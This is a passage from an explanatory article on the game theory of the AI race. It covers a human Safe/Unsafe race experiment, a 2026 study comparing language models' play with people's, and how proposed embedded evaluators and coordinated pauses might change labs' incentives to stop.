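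The best predictor of a player's choice was what the other player had just done. In a simple statistical model, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the other player chose Unsafe as after Safe. Fernández Domingos and Han found this in an exploratory analysis after their registered predictions had failed, and they warn that it doesn't prove cause and effect. The result does fit other experiments in which people copy a partner's cooperation or selfishness.

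The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but this effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first choices (p = 0.113). In the simpler model, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

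Every player could see the other's choices and progress, so the experiment can't show whether secrecy would have made them more careful. It suggests that people who can see a rival's restraint tend to return it, and a lab that stops first has to hope its rivals will do the same. But a player who chose Safe could switch back in the next round, so returning restraint didn't commit anyone to a permanent stop.

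### The same game with language models

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the game to seven language models and compared 60 records of play from each with the records of 340 people. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
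| People | 56% |
| The three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but it didn't play as people did. The other player's last move was the best predictor of the next choice for both people and Claude Sonnet 5, but it was of little use in predicting GPT-5.4-nano's. The researchers also sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play. People appeared in all eleven, while most models appeared in only a few.

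In the models tested this way, telling the model that the company's executive was very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, that share differed by about five points between the most and least cautious, judged by their choice of gamble. A model's caution in this game may therefore depend more on its prompt than on any lasting attitude to risk.

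It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only in a separate, smaller model. That model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. The researchers call their results exploratory and say that the game doesn't represent the full structure of frontier AI labs.

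Both experiments are better evidence about how players respond to each other than about how often labs would cut safety. A person playing for £2 has no investors, colleagues or regulators to answer to, and can't negotiate with the other player. A setback in the game hurts only the player who took the risk, but a real disaster could hurt every lab.

### What the 2026 proposals would let labs see

Some lab leaders have described their problem much as Fudenberg and Koh do. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

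In September, Amodei proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, these were to embed outside evaluators in the labs, coordinate the pace of progress within the industry, and cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

Embedded evaluators could supply either kind of openness. Someone working inside a lab could find out how capable its unreleased models are and whether it has halted a training run. What rivals learn would depend on what the evaluators were allowed to tell them. (Rivals might learn nothing from the White House Accord's auditors, whose findings can stay private.)

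If small leads decide the race and the labs are close, the models imply that it is safer for a lab to tell rivals promptly when it stops but keep its test results confidential. If luck matters more, publishing the results as well could make the race safer. In practice, it may be hard to announce a stop without revealing the results, because a lab that explains why it stopped may also give away what its AI systems can do.

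A lab can benefit from accepting evaluators even if its rivals don't. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, how much a lab loses by stopping first depends on how long the other lab takes to notice. If evaluators can easily confirm that a lab has stopped, its rival notices sooner and the lab loses less. But this also makes it easier for the rival to wait for proof before stopping, and the lab still can't see what the rival is doing.

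Evaluators can confirm that a lab has stopped, but they can't guarantee that its rival will follow. At 75% trust in the example above, cutting the delay from eight years to two broke the agreement, while cutting it to six months made it worthwhile to stop first. Evaluators who reported once a year could therefore be worse than no evaluators, if labs that had trusted each other to stop on an agreed date now preferred to wait for the next report.

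Industry coordination, Amodei's second step, could give the labs a date on which to stop together. This would be most useful in the middle zone of trust, where the labs would keep to such a date but neither would stop first. At lower levels of trust, they would need a reason to keep to it, such as a penalty for continuing. His third step matters because the backward-induction argument holds only if every lab in the race can see the others stop and can respond. A lab abroad that accepted no evaluators could keep racing without anyone knowing, and the others would have less reason to stop.
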